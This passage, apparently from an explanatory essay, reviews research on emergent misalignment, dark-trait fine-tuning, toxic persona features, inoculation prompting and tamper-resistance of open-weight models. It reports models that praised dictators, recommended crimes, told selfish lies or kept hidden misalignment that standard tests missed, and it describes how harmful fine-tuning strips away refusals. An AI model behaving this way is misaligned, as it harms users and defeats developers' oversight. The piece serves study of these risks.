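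For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote a questionnaire about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and compared the models' answers with ratings of 2,500 samples of their writing. Human ratings correlated at 0.51 with AI judges' ratings, but only at 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise found that models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict how they behaved in tasks.

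Those studies looked at ordinary models, and a change as large as the one Lulla and colleagues produced might be better evidence of how a model will behave. Their other tests gave similar results. In some of the dilemmas, neither the results of a harmful act nor any moral rule could justify it. Untrained models endorsed the harm in 22.3% of these, and models trained on all three dark traits endorsed it in 44.3%. The trained models also told more selfish lies, 1.44 in three opportunities compared with 1.03. However, these too were short answers about imaginary situations. Training on such brief replies had also left the models poor at following other instructions, so it is hard to know how they would treat someone in a long conversation.

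### Losing it by accident

Emergent misalignment can start from a narrow task that has nothing to do with how to treat people, whereas Lulla's training data described an unpleasant person. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on a set of 48 they had registered in advance.

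They also trained a model on the same kind of code, but with requests saying it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model had responded to the apparent intent behind the code. Later work has weakened this evidence. In a smaller model, Nadaf found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of samples after training on the plain insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, if anything the reverse of the original result. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model trained on the educational version misbehaved when the test questions resembled its training material.

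Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same fields did not. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for a quick way to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is only a number and gives the model no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

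#### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad advice about brakes could learn many falsehoods about brakes, or it could learn to act as a character who gives people bad advice. The second may require less change to the model if it already represents such characters. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for these representations and found a feature they call the "toxic persona", which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

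In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on four openly available models. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. A little fine-tuning can apparently make a model act like the cruel characters it has learned from human writing.

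None of these rates directly measures how much concern for others a model has lost. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical. Only about one in eleven of their test questions came from a vulnerable user, such as someone who thinks she is pregnant and has been abandoned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. For example, a model might urge people to commit fraud but still comfort the bereaved.

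#### How easily it could happen

A developer is unlikely to train a model on nothing but bad advice, but some could end up in a larger training set. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75% bad examples. The drops in cooperation from one model generation to the next, seen in some models, may also be side effects of training for something else.

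Stopping training early may help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies of models saved throughout training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. It reports that stopping early could avoid 71% of cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. That 71% represents five of seven training runs, so the result is promising but imprecise.

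### Who can retrain a model

Anyone with a model's *weights*, or parameters, can change the model however they like. If the developer keeps the weights private, customers can at most ask it to fine-tune a copy for them. The betting company whose assistant soothed a man into continuing to gamble would have to send its training examples to the developer, which could refuse them or cancel the account. This screening is imperfect. OpenAI's rules excluded 20 statements from Lulla's psychopathy set, but the researchers trained OpenAI's models on the rest.

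If the developer publishes the weights, the betting company can download them and train the model in private. It can also steer the model as it runs. The developer won't see the training data and can't recall the copies.

Few developers seem to test for this before releasing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering. It identifies only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

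### Screening, prevention and repair

A developer that controls the training has more options. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can make a persona vector automatically from a description of the trait. A developer can then watch for drift along the vector, or subtract it after fine-tuning to suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to flag training examples likely to push a model toward an unwanted trait.

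They also found a way to prevent the drift. As *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes it, they steer the model *toward* the unwanted behaviour during training so that it doesn't learn that behaviour. Suppose a model's activation along a cruelty direction starts at 0, but the model fits some callous training examples best when it is 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces the 5 by itself. If software adds the 5 during training, there is little pressure on the weights to change. When the developer switches the software off, the activation returns to about 0.

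Inoculation prompting does a similar job with words. Each training example comes with an instruction to behave badly, so the model learns less from the bad answer about how to behave without that instruction. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three settings it tested. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the preparation to an earlier stage of training. In one comparison, the rate of misaligned answers outside the training topic fell from 41% to 17%.

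#### Retraining a model that has gone wrong

Misalignment can look surprisingly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to programming. Good behaviour apparently generalises from narrow training much as bad behaviour does.

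But later training on good examples may only hide the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the original training material. Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar result. With a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when the format of the request resembled the code. Inoculation prompting also left hidden misalignment, though less when the model was trained on its own outputs.

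A company might train a model on a debt collector's letters and later try to repair it by training it on thousands of kind conversations. The model could then comfort a widow who writes about her husband, but still threaten her when the same facts appear on an overdue bill. Tests that use only friendly conversation would miss the threats.

Examining a model's internal activity may reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. They caution that this was an easy case, since they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning had been brief.

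### Making models hard to tamper with

None of these methods stops someone who has the weights and wants a callous model. That requires protection in the weights that survives tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models, five of which already had defences, would still refuse harmful requests after tampering. It scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Two larger models, tested separately, were no safer.

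The researchers then applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One model that came with defences had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than its undefended counterpart, but it scored only about 0.18 on the ability test, compared with 0.45. Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After the researchers tuned one of them, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model, but only to 0.41 in another. Such a defence could still help against careless fine-tuning, because even training on harmless material made the models somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests.

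These tests measure refusal, but a model can refuse to help with a crime and still be indifferent to the person it is talking to. Concern for others also has to show in responses to ordinary requests, where there is nothing obvious to refuse, so it may be harder to protect and to test.

A method that stopped further training from removing a model's concern for others would also make it hard to correct a model that cared about the wrong things.

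### A module or a disposition spread through the network

LeCun wants to put an agent's basic drives in a separate, fixed module. Such a module is easy to find, so anyone with the model's weights could bypass it, but its owner could also inspect it, compare it with the original and restore it. When a model instead learns concern for others from text, there is no single component to bypass, yet training on a few dozen questionnaire answers seems to have shifted that concern.

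A term in a reward function, by contrast, isn't part of the finished agent. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* explains that designers can add a social term either to the reward, which also changes the future rewards the agent learns to expect, or to the number that determines how strongly training reinforces each action, which leaves the reward unchanged. Either way, the term affects the agent only during training, so deleting it later changes nothing until someone trains the agent again. Deleting LeCun's module would immediately change an agent that consults it before every decision.

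Nadaf's experiment offers indirect evidence on this question, because it concerns a harmful disposition rather than a kind one. Before training a 14-billion-parameter model on bad data, he compared how it represented a reckless speaker and a cautious one, and found a small set of directions in its activations that separated the two in four unrelated fields. When he blocked these directions throughout the training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. However, blocking the directions he had found also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

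After training, Nadaf tried to remove the disposition by editing the weights in three different ways, and all three failed. After the most thorough edit, the structure re-formed almost entirely inside the space he had cleared. So although the disposition was compact enough to block while the model was running, it was too spread out to cut from the weights. If kindness is stored the same way, deleting it with a single edit could be difficult, but steering against it or retraining the model could still be easy. This is a guess based on one researcher's work on one model.

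OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment weakens some features as well as strengthening the toxic ones, and that reactivating any of several weakened features can make a misaligned model behave well again. Yet suppressing many of these features in a normal model did little to make it misaligned. Perhaps several features support good behaviour, and a model can still behave well without any one of them. If so, the symmetry in the reward formula doesn't carry over neatly to a trained network.

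Researchers could make a direct comparison by building two versions of one model that are equally considerate in tests. One version would have its concern for others in a separate module, while the other would have it spread through the network by training. An outside team would get the weights of both and the same budget for making each one callous without making it less capable. The researchers could then count how many training examples it took to corrupt each version, and how many to repair it.
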